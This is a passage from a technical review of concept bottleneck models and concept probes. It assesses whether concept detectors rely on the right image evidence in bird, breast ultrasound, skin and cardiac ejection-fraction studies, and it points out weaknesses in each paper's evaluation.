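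Their correction results are harder to interpret. For a soft joint CBM, task accuracy averaged over increasing numbers of corrections was 54.4% without the penalty and 65.6% with it. But the paper also says the penalised model's accuracy starts at 72.7% before any corrections and rises with each one, which would put its average above 72.7%. The two experiments may therefore have used different models. Neither result shows whether a "yellow crown" detector uses the crown.

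#### Changing the probe

Hard accuracy is a useful independent check for probes because *Probing the Probes* didn't train any of them on images with random backgrounds. Averaging the mask-trained and ordinary directions, with the same weights at every position, gave nearly the same hard accuracy as mask training alone, without its large loss of ordinary accuracy. This looks like the best compromise, although its hard accuracy of 59% is still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

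The remaining remedy starts from the probe trained on false positives. Let $v$ be the original CAV and $v_{\text{fp}}$ the false-positive CAV, both of length 1. The corrected direction is

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - (v_{\text{fp}} \cdot v)\,v_{\text{fp}}.$$

At the average similarity of 0.62, this removes about 38% of the squared length of $v$. Synthetic images that strongly activate the new direction for "car" contain less road and vegetation. The paper doesn't report the new direction's accuracy, hard accuracy or segmentation score.

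A probe's score can still depend on the background even when the probe is perpendicular to the false-positive direction. Suppose two activations both rise when a picture contains grass, but the false-positive direction includes only one of them. Removing that direction leaves the other, so the score still rises with grass. Removal can also discard real evidence, such as wheels learned from pictures of buses. A simpler alternative is to retrain the original probe with the false positives added as negatives. *Probing the Probes* acknowledges that its method assumes removal works better than retraining, but doesn't compare the two.

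### Concept grounding in medical images

A class lookup like the one on CUB shouldn't work on medical datasets that label concepts for each image or lesion. But concept detectors can still rely on the diagnosis, on other concepts or on the wrong region.

*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Tonmoy, Che and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's concept predictions relied on the wrong region of the image. The study used 16 yes-or-no concepts that radiologists use to describe breast lesions, such as shape, margin and shadowing. The dataset outlines each lesion but not the evidence for each concept, so the researchers defined two zones. They used a slightly enlarged outline for concepts about the lesion itself and a band just below it for shadowing and similar effects.

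The model produces a 14-by-14 map for each concept and averages the highest quarter of its values to get the concept's score. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation to compare a standard CBM with one trained to concentrate each map in its zone. They also repeated the training with lesion outlines they had shrunk, but always used the correct outlines for scoring. The last row shows one of five degrees of shrinking.

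| Model | Diagnosis AUC-ROC | Concept AUC-ROC | Activation inside the lesion | Peak inside the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.869 | 0.741 | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Trained with zones | 0.892 | 0.771 | 81.5% | 91.5% |
| Trained with shrunken zones | 0.869 | 0.767 | 87.9% | 92.9% |

The standard CBM's maps were mostly outside the lesion, much as standard CBMs on CUB often highlight the wrong part of the bird. However, the paper doesn't give the average share of the image that the lesions cover. If they covered about 15%, an evenly spread map would match the first figure.

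The improvement to 81.5% is weak evidence of grounding, because the training objective directly rewards the share of activation inside the zone. The 0.03 rise in concept AUC-ROC is more independent evidence, but it is no larger than the variation between folds. Shrinking the outlines raised the share inside the lesion further, but diagnostic performance fell back to the standard CBM's level.

The design also lets evidence from outside the lesion affect a well-localised detector. The highest quarter of a 14-by-14 map is 49 cells, so if the lesion covers only 30 cells, at least 19 of the averaged values come from elsewhere. Each cell's features can also depend on a wider area of the image. Tonmoy's team report no occlusion test, but their outlines would make it easy to compare the effect of hiding the lesion with that of hiding an equal area of ordinary tissue.

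Results on photographs of skin disease also depend on the test. Jeon and colleagues found that an ordinary label-free CBM and their own model had similar localisation scores but differed more when the lesion was deleted. The highlighted area contained the lesion's marked point for 86.6% of concepts in the ordinary model and 84.6% in theirs. Deleting the lesion left 81% of the concept score in the ordinary model and 66% in theirs.

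*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) describes a method for naming the features a trained classifier uses. On magnified skin images, most of the named concepts fell on the lesion's border and the nearby skin. Removing them had little effect on the diagnosis because the pigment patterns inside the lesion remained.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, judged localisation only by eye, although their skin dataset includes marked concept regions. They found that the prototype model of Huang and colleagues often highlighted background noise. But they made its maps with Grad-CAM rather than the model's own prototypes, so this isn't a fair test of whether its gains on birds carry over. Their own model had an average concept F1 score of 63% on skin images and 39% on chest x-rays, so it predicts concepts poorly whether or not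 those predictions are grounded.

Medical concepts can also be measurements, and these can fail in a way that no test of location would reveal. Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, trained a model to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The model's two concepts were the ventricle's volume when full and its volume after contracting. Volumes of 120 and 60 millilitres give an ejection fraction of 50%, but so do volumes of 2 and 1, so training only on the ejection fraction left the scale of the predicted volumes undetermined.

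On 1,276 test videos, the model's average error in ejection fraction was 6.9 percentage points, slightly better than the 7.1 of a model that predicted ejection fraction directly. But its predicted volumes were all below about 2 millilitres and had a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 35.7 and 45.7 for the true volumes. Training on volumes in millilitres cut the average error in the full ventricle's volume from 89.8 to 25.8 millilitres and raised the ejection-fraction error by 0.4 percentage points. The predicted volumes still varied only about half as much as the true ones.
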